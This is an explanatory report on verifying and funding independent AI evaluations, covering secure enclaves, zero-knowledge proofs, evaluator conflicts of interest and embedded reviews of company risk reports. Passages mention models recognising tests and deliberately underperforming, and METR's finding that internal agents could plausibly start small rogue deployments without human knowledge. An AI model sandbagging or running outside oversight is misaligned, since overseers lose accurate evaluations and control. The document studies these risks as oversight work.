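2. One side starts the enclave, which creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a file with the public key, but only the enclave can decrypt it.
3. The chip signs a hash of the enclave's software together with the public key. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one it expected.
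4. Each side encrypts its files and sends them to the enclave.
5. The enclave decrypts and hashes the files, runs the test and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as a total score.
6. The chip signs a record that links the score to the hashes of the weights, questions and code.
7. A reader checks the signature and compares the hashes with those from the first step.

The third step depends on someone having examined the software. A hash shows only that the enclave runs one particular program, which might contain a line that sends the questions to the developer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends software that anyone can rebuild from public source code to get the same hash. A single outsider can then expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and getting a different hash. The manufacturer's own low-level software is closed, so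 both sides still have to trust the manufacturer.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a working version at the University of Cambridge and described it in *Attestable Audits* (2025). They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small downloadable model, in an enclave on Amazon's cloud. Because the enclave had limited memory and could use only ordinary processors, they compressed the weights to four bits each. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge (MMLU), summarising and toxic conversation.

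| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics chip (GPU), no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the ratio as 21.7, but in its results that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, since the enclave only roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues think accuracy differed because the GPU ran the model without the four-bit compression and with a different limit on text length.

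A record from this enclave therefore describes the compressed model. To connect the record to the original model, the developer can compress the original in an enclave too, where the chip signs the hashes of both versions. The signature proves that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

The design assumes that the hardware vendor, in this case Amazon, is honest and its chips are sound. Researchers have found flaws in several makes of secure hardware, including some that could expose data or let someone interfere with a computation. Manufacturers issue fixes, and a verifier can reject a signature from an outdated version, but a flaw discovered after a test casts doubt on the existing record. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several vendors, so that readers can choose which one to trust. However, this puts the weights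 and questions in several enclaves, and a breach of any one is enough to leak them.

### The first test of a closed model

GPUs with built-in enclaves have since removed most of the overhead. In 2024, Anthropic, AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined tried the method with such chips. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the test used a public model, GPT-2, and public biology questions, and the evaluation took under two hours once everything was in place.

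In August 2026, Google announced the first such test in which the model and prompts were actually secret. The auditing institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, on unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute separately tested the model on harmful content specific to Singapore. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. OpenMined's software, PySyft, ran code only after both sides had approved it.

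In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. The technical report by Trask and colleagues shows that the secrecy of the prompts still depended partly on trusting Google.

The code that runs Gemini is also a trade secret, and if AVERI can't read it, AVERI can't be sure that it doesn't copy the prompts and send them out. Trask and colleagues' solution is to let each side black out parts of its code if the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list. Those functions do things like adding and multiplying, and none of them can send data anywhere. But Gemini relies on Google's own versions of many functions, and replacing them would have been too much work for the pilot, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code remained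 unchecked.

Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the company that owns the computers, and here that company was also the developer. Still, the pilot made it much harder for Google to learn the questions than if AVERI had sent them over an ordinary connection. A second pilot would be much more convincing if it used a different cloud company and code that the evaluators could check in full.

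Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the method rather than about Gemini's safety. They did not measure how much the enclave slowed the model, but cite Nvidia's figure of less than 5%. In their experience, the main burden was the time people spent on legal agreements and code review.

### Studying a model's internals without taking the weights

Both evaluators in the Gemini pilot worked with prompts and answers. Some questions about a model, such as whether it silently recognises a test, call for access to its internals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes how to allow this in an enclave. It has three main parts:

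- Secure hardware holds the weights.
- A standard interface gives evaluators useful internal signals, but not the weights themselves.
- A controlled exit limits how much of this data leaves the system.

For example, an evaluator who wants to know how often a model recognises a test could run a probe on its activations inside the enclave. The enclave might then release only one number per prompt, or only an average, and withhold the thousands of activations used to compute it. Stricter limits on what is released protect the developer better but make it harder for the evaluator to investigate an unexpected result.

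According to the proposal, the secure hardware is ready for use. The interface and its tools have been designed but not yet built or tested. The proposal also describes three ways to set up the system, each of which divides trust differently between the parties.

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried part of a similar design. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) report that Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 chips in secure mode and read its activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from AISI. The secure mode slowed ordinary use of the model by 6.7%, and use with the tool attached by 33.4%. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, which supplied the secure platform, so they have a commercial interest in these figures.

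The percentages also exclude a larger slowdown. To copy activations, the tool turns off a shortcut that normally lets the GPU run many operations with a single instruction. In timings for another setup, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tool, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the secure mode, nearly five times as long as normal. That is still acceptable for a test of a few thousand prompts, and a tool that kept the shortcut for most of the model would reduce the slowdown.

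These experiments make it hard for a developer to argue that secure access is technically impossible. But GLM-5.1's weights are available for download, so the test had nothing to protect. No one has yet shown the ICML design working on a closed frontier model, and in November 2026 OpenMined was still only proposing a European pilot with a frontier developer. Hardware may also be an obstacle for some developers. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Google's TPU chips did not yet support this kind of protection in October 2025. A developer that relies on such chips would have to move its model to other hardware for the test, which could slightly change the model's answers.

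### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader check mathematically that a computation produced a certain output, without having to trust a chip or see the secret numbers that went into the computation.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to AI benchmarks. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that readers can check without exchanging messages with the prover. The developer first translates the model's calculation into a long list of small equations, for example that one number is the product of two others. If the developer ran the model correctly, its numbers satisfy all of the equations. The proof lets a reader confirm that the equations hold without seeing the numbers. It also contains a hash of the weights, so the reader can tell that the same model answered every question.

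The developer makes one proof for each output and bundles them. Anyone with the bundle can calculate the score. To hide the individual answers, the developer can add another proof that reveals only the accuracy. The questions can stay private as well. A regulator could publish the hash of a secret benchmark, and developers could then prove how two models scored on the same questions.

Making a proof takes much longer than checking one. South and colleagues' most demanding example was nanoGPT, a toy language model with 250,000 parameters. They converted its calculation into about 9.4 million equations. Making one proof took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte key, while checking it took less than three seconds. A language model also needs a separate proof for every token it writes, so proving a 100-token answer would take about 77 hours on one machine, although several machines could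 work on it at once.

These figures are from 2024 and are not a guide to what the proofs require today. South and colleagues already cited other groups that had made proofs practical for small language models. But a year later, Schnabl and colleagues still described such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own method, and *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats them as a fallback to use if they mature.

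Spot checks can reduce the computation spent on proofs. A provider could answer customers at once and later prove that an answer came from the promised model only if someone challenges it. Suppose a provider secretly sends a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model. If customers challenge 30 answers at random, there is a 96% chance that at least one came from the cheaper model, and the provider could not produce a valid proof for it. Statistical tests of model identity need far more answers to detect partial substitution like this.

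| | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | A genuine chip ran the stated software on the stated weights and questions, with this result | A model with the stated hash produced these outputs |
| Who must be trusted | The chip's manufacturer and whoever checked the software; in the Gemini pilot, also Google | The designers of the proof software, and the people who created a set-up file it needs; no chip maker |
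| Cost | 6.7% more time for ordinary use of GLM-5.1 and 33.4% with internal access, as McCann-Sayles and Verma report | 46 minutes per token for nanoGPT in the 2024 tests by South and colleagues |
| Scale | About 744 billion parameters for a downloadable model; one small closed model | A language model with 250,000 parameters in the same 2024 tests |

Of the two methods, only secure hardware looks practical for frontier models soon. Zero-knowledge proofs are more attractive where the model is small, or where the two sides can't agree on a hardware manufacturer to trust, as might happen between rival governments.

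### What a valid record leaves open

A valid signature or proof shows that a stated computation ran. If someone had run SWE-bench Verified in an enclave, the signature would have been valid even though the faulty tests rejected correct fixes. Secrecy can make such faults harder to find, as it did with FrontierMath, so the agreed checker should review the questions as well as their hash.

A valid record also doesn't show that the model did its best. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 could both carry genuine signatures. A reader could tell from the hashes that the harnesses were different, but not that the weaker one had held the model back. A model might also recognise the test and deliberately do badly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to underperform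 on them.

Developers can also choose which results to publish. Trask and colleagues cite research that found one frontier developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the best score. Enclaves would not prevent this, since each of the 27 results could have a valid signature. A public log would help if it recorded every test when it started, because readers could see how many tests had no published result.

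Part of an evaluation may also take place outside the protected computation. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them by hand. This was sensible, because automatic graders often disagree with people, but a signature from the chip cannot verify those judgements.

The hardest thing to show is that the tested model is the same as the one on sale. McCann-Sayles and Verma list certainty about testing the correct weights as a benefit of enclaves, but an enclave's attestation only confirms that the weights match a hash. Someone still has to show that the public product uses weights with that hash.

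Schnabl and colleagues propose a way to show customers that they are using the tested model. The developer would also serve customers from an enclave, which would not start if the model's hash differed from the one in the audit record. Each answer would come with a signed statement linking it to the tested model and its score. Developers would have to run their public services on secure hardware, at a scale far beyond a single evaluation. They would also need a new audit after every change to the weights, because any change produces a new hash. The hash check would not detect changes to the system prompt or the classifiers around the model unless the signed record covered those too.

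## Money, jobs and future access as threats to independence

Even when a chip's signature shows which model produced an answer, the person judging the answer may have a reason to be lenient. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that evaluators have no uniform rules and face potential conflicts of interest and "a lopsided power dynamic" with developers.

When an auditor has a conflict of interest, readers who can't repeat the tests can't tell an honest favourable report from a dishonest one. They therefore have good reason to discount any favourable report from that auditor, even though it may be true.

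### How a developer can influence an evaluator

Fees are the most visible influence. A developer that chooses and pays its evaluator can choose a different one next time.

An auditor's other business with the company it audits can be worth more than the audit fee. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and also earned millions from it in consulting fees. They write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client, and that Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions.

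Share ownership can create a conflict of interest in either direction. Evaluators recruit some of their staff from AI companies, and these recruits may still own a former employer's shares and not yet be allowed to sell them. A developer may also own part of an evaluator.

Job offers affect individuals, so they are a problem even for a nonprofit that earns nothing from developers. Koivula and Tlaie compare evaluators who later join a company they tested to regulators who go to work for firms they used to oversee.

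An investor in an AI company can influence the company's evaluator less directly if they also donate to the charity that funds it. Even if the investor asks for nothing, the evaluator may be reluctant to publish a report that would cost its main supporter a lot of money.

Developers also give evaluators free computation. METR acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided it with access and tokens, and that it uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew them, METR would lose resources for its other work along with the chance to test a model.

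Future access may be the strongest influence on evaluators. An organisation that exists to test unreleased models has little to do without them, and the developer decides who gets to test the next one. Evaluators know this, so they can feel pressure even if the developer never makes a threat.

### When a false report would pay

A simple model shows how these influences combine. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that an evaluator has found something alarming and considers writing a favourable but false report. The false report pays if

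V > p × L

where V is the value of the developer's continued goodwill, p is the chance that someone exposes the report, and L is the loss from exposure.

Suppose a developer's goodwill is worth $5 million to an evaluator, with $2 million from fees and $3 million from future access, which helps the evaluator attract grants and staff. If a false report were exposed, the evaluator would lose $20 million as donors and clients left. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $2 million, so the false report pays. It still pays if the evaluator refuses all fees, because future access alone is worth $3 million.

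| Situation | Value of goodwill | Chance of exposure | Expected loss | Does a false report pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator takes fees and hopes for future access | $5 million | 10% | $2 million | Yes |
| Evaluator refuses fees | $3 million | 10% | $2 million | Yes |
| Evaluator refuses fees and has guaranteed access | $0.5 million | 10% | $2 million | No |
| Evaluator takes fees, but a second team may repeat the test | $5 million | 40% | $8 million | No |

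The $500,000 in the third row stands for whatever else the developer can offer, such as jobs. Refusing fees helps, because honesty then becomes the better choice at a 15% chance of exposure instead of 25%, but most of the temptation remains.

The last row connects independence with reproducibility. Anyone can rerun a public test on a downloadable model, so the chance of exposure is high. In a secret test of an unreleased model, that chance may be close to zero, and then even a small favour from the developer is worth more than the expected loss.

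The model leaves out a good deal, including that most evaluators presumably care about the truth and would not consider such a report at any price. A more realistic worry is that they soften an honest report, for example by choosing a gentler word or putting an awkward result in an appendix. Outsiders rarely notice such changes, so p is small, and an evaluator that gets caught can plausibly defend them, so L is small too.

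A developer can also benefit from choosing its evaluator even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators have a 50%, 70% and 90% chance of detecting a dangerous ability. The chance of missing it is 50% if the developer picks the first evaluator, but 30% if someone else picks one at random.

Developers also don't always punish criticism, although the model assumes they do. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The review found that a survey on the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR employee-level access that October. This is encouraging, but a small start-up could not count on the same treatment, because METR is the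 best-known evaluator in the field and people would notice if Anthropic dropped it.

### What happened when auditors in Gujarat stopped working for their clients

The best evidence on how to reduce such conflicts comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants. The old system continued at 240 of them. At the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

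1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool of money paid the auditors.
3. The fee was fixed, and high enough to cover proper measurements.
4. Technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched these back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings were just under the limit.

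Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. The plants responded by cutting their combined air and water pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. That is modest compared with the differences between plants, but the worst polluters made the largest reductions. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure pollution, so the incentives, rather than a lack of skill, caused the false readings.

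The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. This is unfortunate for AI, where some of the changes would be much easier to copy than others.

Central payment carries over best because it needs only an organisation that both sides accept to hold the money. Fixed fees would need some adjustment because one evaluation may take a week and another four months, but a fund could set a standard rate for each type of work.

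Randomly assigning evaluators to developers is harder in a field with so few of both. Perhaps three organisations could competently run a particular biological test, and a cybersecurity firm couldn't replace them. An evaluator would also be assigned to the same developer again within a year or two, so it would still have some reason to stay on good terms. Still, drawing at random from even three qualified evaluators would stop the developer from picking the most lenient.

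Back-checks would be the most valuable feature and the hardest to arrange. A technician in Gujarat could return to the same chimney, but a second AI evaluator needs an archived checkpoint, the original questions and the same level of access. Suppose a fund repeated one evaluation in five and a repeat always exposed a false report. In the invented example, the chance of exposure would rise from 10% to 28% and the expected loss would rise to $5.6 million, more than even the full $5 million of goodwill.

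More truthful reports led to cleaner plants in Gujarat, probably because the state had legal limits on pollution and a regulator that could penalise plants for exceeding them. There are few comparable limits for AI models, so truthful reports alone may change developers' behaviour less.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's standard and its letter

Evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve research organisations, including METR and Transluce. In *AI Evaluator Forum*, its invitation to the network's public launch in San Diego, Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations. The Forum's standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), covers independence, access and transparency, and METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Evaluators are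 well placed to know how a developer can obstruct their work, but they also have a reason to write conditions that they already meet.

AEF-1 sets one firm condition on independence, in section 2.2: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Its other rules on independence are duties to disclose. Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including shares, and the checklist they complete asks whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator can therefore have many ties to a developer and still meet the standard, as long as the developer doesn't control it and it discloses the ties.

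The public letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 18 September 2026 is stricter in several ways. It concerns embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer, and sets out five conditions:

- **Independence.** Frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, which should have full editorial control. This condition also contains the bans on other significant business and on pay that depends on the findings.
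- **Different viewpoints.** Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- **Transparency.** Besides being open about their methods and access, evaluators should reveal their findings and the other terms of the work. They should also be able to speak directly to the developer's board.
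- **Protection from retaliation.** A developer should not be able to punish an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion. Evaluators need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue after such a conclusion.
- **Access.** Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk work, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. Data belonging to customers is an exception.

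The fourth condition most directly addresses the incentive to please a developer. It mentions lawsuits and funding but not the loss of future access, although refusing to invite a critical evaluator back would surely count as retaliation too.

The letter names AEF-1 as an example of such conditions and cites the standard's early use by Transluce, METR and SecureBio, but says much more work is needed. Its signatories include well-known academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who all signed in a personal capacity. Several other signatories run organisations that would probably get more work if developers followed the letter's advice.

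### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the Forum's members are independent enough to oversee anyone. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he finds that wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities support evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. He asks how readers would feel about similar arrangements if the companies were BP and Shell.

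Bak-Coleman also applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. METR's staff have to imagine publishing every detail of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. He thinks many outsiders would trust it less.

People involved in the Forum responded by referring him to AEF-1. He read it and, five days after his first critique, published a second, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). It quotes the standard, so readers can check each objection against the text.

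His point about **recent employment** is the most convincing. The checklist asks only whether staff *simultaneously* work for the developer or a competitor. PNAS, a leading scientific journal, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman gives three examples of what the checklist question misses:

- METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic involved an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No".
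- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to its safety report on GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist does not mention the earlier job.

In the first example, "No" was the correct answer to the question. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is the assessment's own disclosures section, so METR did tell its readers about them. The checklist question missed the talks, but the general duty in section 2.4 covered them. In the third example, that duty should arguably have covered the researcher's earlier job too, but it leaves evaluators to decide what is relevant. A question about the past four years and any pending job offers would fix most of these problems with little extra work.

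Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and then sets up an evaluator to test it. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. Bak-Coleman says no specific prompt in the checklist would catch this. The example shows that the checklist is incomplete, but section 2.4 of the standard still requires the evaluator to disclose "potential conflicts of interest", which on any ordinary reading include the sister's shares and the father's investment.

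A more serious gap is that Section 2.2 of AEF-1 rules out control of an evaluator by the developer whose system it tests, but not by a rival developer. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. Bak-Coleman adds that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

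An evaluator that receives money from a developer's rival might be too harsh rather than too lenient, which would also mislead readers. American heart associations have a stricter rule for the panels that write their medical guidelines. A member with ties to the maker of a competing product may join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations those ties affect. In its letter, the Forum objects to ownership by *any* frontier developer, which goes further than AEF-1, but it doesn't say whether a minority stake counts.

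Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Section 2.2 as worded doesn't cover these stakes, because a donor who owns shares in a developer is not the developer. Section 2.4 would apply only if the evaluator knew about the donor's investments and considered them relevant. An evaluator could ask its largest donors what stakes they hold in AI companies and publish the answers.

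His last objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with future access. He is right, and a longer checklist would not help. Every evaluator that hopes to test a developer's next model has the same interest in staying on good terms with that developer, so disclosing this interest would not help readers decide which evaluator to believe. The remedy has to come from outside the evaluator, through a law or contract that guarantees access regardless of what the evaluator's last report concluded.

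Bak-Coleman documents many ties but no case in which one changed a finding. He would probably say this misses the point, because he is concerned with how the whole structure looks to the public as well as with actual influence. He expects others to tell him that some billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs, but neither response would satisfy him.

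A better defence of the evaluators is that expertise is scarce. Most people who know how to build and test a frontier model learned it at a developer, so evaluators hire from developers much as financial regulators hire from banks. Evaluators that refused to employ anyone with a recent tie to a developer might be more independent but worse at finding dangerous abilities. This is a good reason not to ban such people from the field, but a weak reason to leave their ties undisclosed or to let them evaluate their former employers.

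### Accenture and METR

On the same day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture's staff will attack the newest models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly, though it said in the announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet.

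The two companies already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture is now the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, a few days earlier.

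This arrangement fails the letter's condition on other significant business, because Accenture earns money by helping companies adopt Claude. A finding that Claude is unsafe could reduce demand for those services. This conflict may be a bigger problem than the evaluation fee, and it would remain if a government paid the fee instead.

Accenture is a very large company with many other clients, which should make it less dependent on Anthropic than a small evaluator would be, and it has a valuable reputation to protect. The same was true of Arthur Andersen and Enron. (Accenture itself began as Andersen's consulting business and separated from it in 2000, before Enron collapsed.)

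METR takes no fees from developers, so it has none to lose by criticising them. It relies on donations, including about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic donors, which it announced in 2024. A large donation that covers several years also helps an evaluator stay independent, because the evaluator doesn't need to please anyone to pay next month's salaries.

METR is still exposed to two of the influences that Bak-Coleman describes, its donors' interests and its need for future access, and it receives free computing power. Donations can't solve the access problem, because a developer can refuse to let METR test its models. But METR does not sell services that depend on the success of the models it tests, so on independence alone, readers have more reason to trust a favourable report from METR than one from Accenture. But Accenture has more money, which may let it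 run larger and longer tests.

### Who else could pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each leading developer would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for example 0.05%. In 2025 they estimated this spending at $19 billion to $100 billion per company, which would make each contribution roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund, rather than the developer, would select and pay the evaluators. For comparison, Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its work with Accenture.

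An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference. They would also move to a different developer after a set period. Rotation is less attractive in a small field, because an evaluator may need months to understand one company's systems and would take that knowledge with them when they moved.

Pooled funding separates an evaluator's payment from any particular report, but developers still share an interest in lenient evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, should provide the initial money, so the rules on who qualifies as an evaluator would need protection from the influence of the companies that pay.

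The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body with more authority. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that choose to take part, and assign an auditor to each audit. This is the closest of all the proposals to the Gujarat experiment, because it combines central payment with neutral assignment.

Its main weakness is that developers can opt out. A company that expects a bad result has the most reason to do so, unless its customers or insurers insist on an audit. The Federation also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. It therefore wants private auditors to do the work under government oversight, but a politicised agency could still pressure the auditors it accredits.

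Governments can also run the tests themselves, as the British and American institutes do. Their staff don't need a developer's fees or a donor's approval. But a government may want its own country's AI companies to succeed, and CAISI, the American institute, still depends on voluntary agreements for access.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contract, as with Accenture | The developer | The developer | A critical report may cost the evaluator money |
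| Donations, as with METR | Philanthropists | Usually the developer, by granting access | Donors may have interests of their own |
| Pooled fund | Developers together | The fund | Developers may influence the fund's rules |
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Developers can stay out |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The government | Political pressure |

Developers would still control access under any of these funding sources unless the arrangement also required them to provide it. A pooled fund could include that requirement in its membership rules, so that a developer that shut out an assigned evaluator would be publicly in breach. This would be a bigger improvement than changing who pays METR, which has already given up fees.

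### The charge that evaluators lend companies legitimacy

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think that outside evaluations do harm even when they are accurate. They argue that a test reduces risk only if someone has to act on a bad result, and developers usually don't have to. They also object that evaluations let a company carry on until an outsider shows that its model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that the model is safe. Meanwhile, the company can present its work with evaluators as a sign of responsibility, and politicians may feel less need to regulate.

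Recent events give this argument some support. According to NPR, the White House accord of September 2026, which included a voluntary pledge on outside auditors, was a sign that the government would not regulate for now.

A law that requires outside evaluations is of little use if nobody knows how to run them, and legislators can more easily require evaluations that already exist. The Federation of American Scientists expects evaluation to be a core part of AI governance because of laws such as the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Evaluators also give the public information that could support stricter rules, as AISI did with its report on Astra's out-of-scope attacks.

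This answer works only if evaluators can publish bad news and readers understand how little a particular test covered. It is weakest when a company names an evaluator at a product launch and the evaluator can't explain what it was unable to examine. METR made that kind of misuse harder by warning that its work on GPT-5.6 Sol was not robust formal oversight.

Evaluators can also partly answer the objection about the burden of proof by assessing whether a company has made its case. A report that a test found no dangerous ability leaves that burden on outsiders. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, it concluded that the company had not made its case.

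## Evaluators inside AI companies and control over publication

Developers now let a few outside evaluators read internal documents, question staff and work in their offices. These evaluators can investigate things that external tests can't, such as whether a company's safety argument matches its private evidence. But readers see only what the evaluators can publish. The work's value to the public depends on what the evaluators could see and who controlled the final text.

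### Reviewing a company's own risk report

In the simplest arrangement, the company assesses itself and an outsider reviews the result. In the "Risks from automated R&D" section of its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence came from an internal survey about how people used the model.

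METR asked whether the evidence supported the argument, whether the report presented it adequately, and what Anthropic should do better. It worked from the report, non-public material from Anthropic, and non-public information from an earlier review.

METR criticised the survey for its small sample, the framing of its questions and answer options that were too coarse. METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", but in a small survey that answer could have been the only "yes". METR objected that the argument as a whole considered only full automation of research, because a model that greatly speeds up AI research without fully automating it could also add to the danger.

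METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, although it found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. With only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed. But METR had since tested the model, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in a key field. Anthropic was therefore probably right, but for reasons that its report did not establish. A reader told only that METR agreed, or only that it found the evidence inadequate, would be misled. For later models, the inadequate evidence matters more than the agreement, because similarly weak evidence could support the wrong conclusion about a more capable successor.

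METR published two versions of its review. The original covers the report as METR first received it, and the updated version covers it with the changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text. METR recommends the original, and promised a further update if Anthropic's actual changes affected its opinion. An appendix to each version explains how the two differ.

Publishing both the original and updated reviews is good practice. The original shows readers how good Anthropic's argument was before an outsider corrected it, but some of its criticisms might have puzzled people reading the revised report if METR had not also published the update. The expected changes did not remove the main problem. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still concludes that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.

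METR's March 2026 review of a separate report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, also covered Anthropic's redactions (METR, 2026). METR read the unredacted text and judged the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. It tried to mark each place where its own conclusions relied on non-public evidence. Outsiders can't judge a redaction without seeing the text it hides, so this kind of check is one of the most useful things an evaluator with private access can do.

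Outside reviewers covered more of Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026. METR had reviewed one section of the February report and reviewed two of the August report, publishing its review of "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" on 20 October and its review of "Risks from automated R&D" on 5 November. SecureBio took on the chapter about chemical and biological weapons, after a pilot review of the previous report. The reviews still come out well after the reports. METR's review of the February report appeared on 8 May, so readers had only Anthropic's account for more than two months.

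### How METR made its Frontier Risk Report

In a review like this, the company chooses the argument and the outsider responds. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, METR made the assessment itself. It asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The process had five steps:

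1. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning text.
2. Each company also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
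5. METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response to their comments.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on arrangements like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, where METR needed OpenAI's approval. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in that period but could not have made them very hard to stop.

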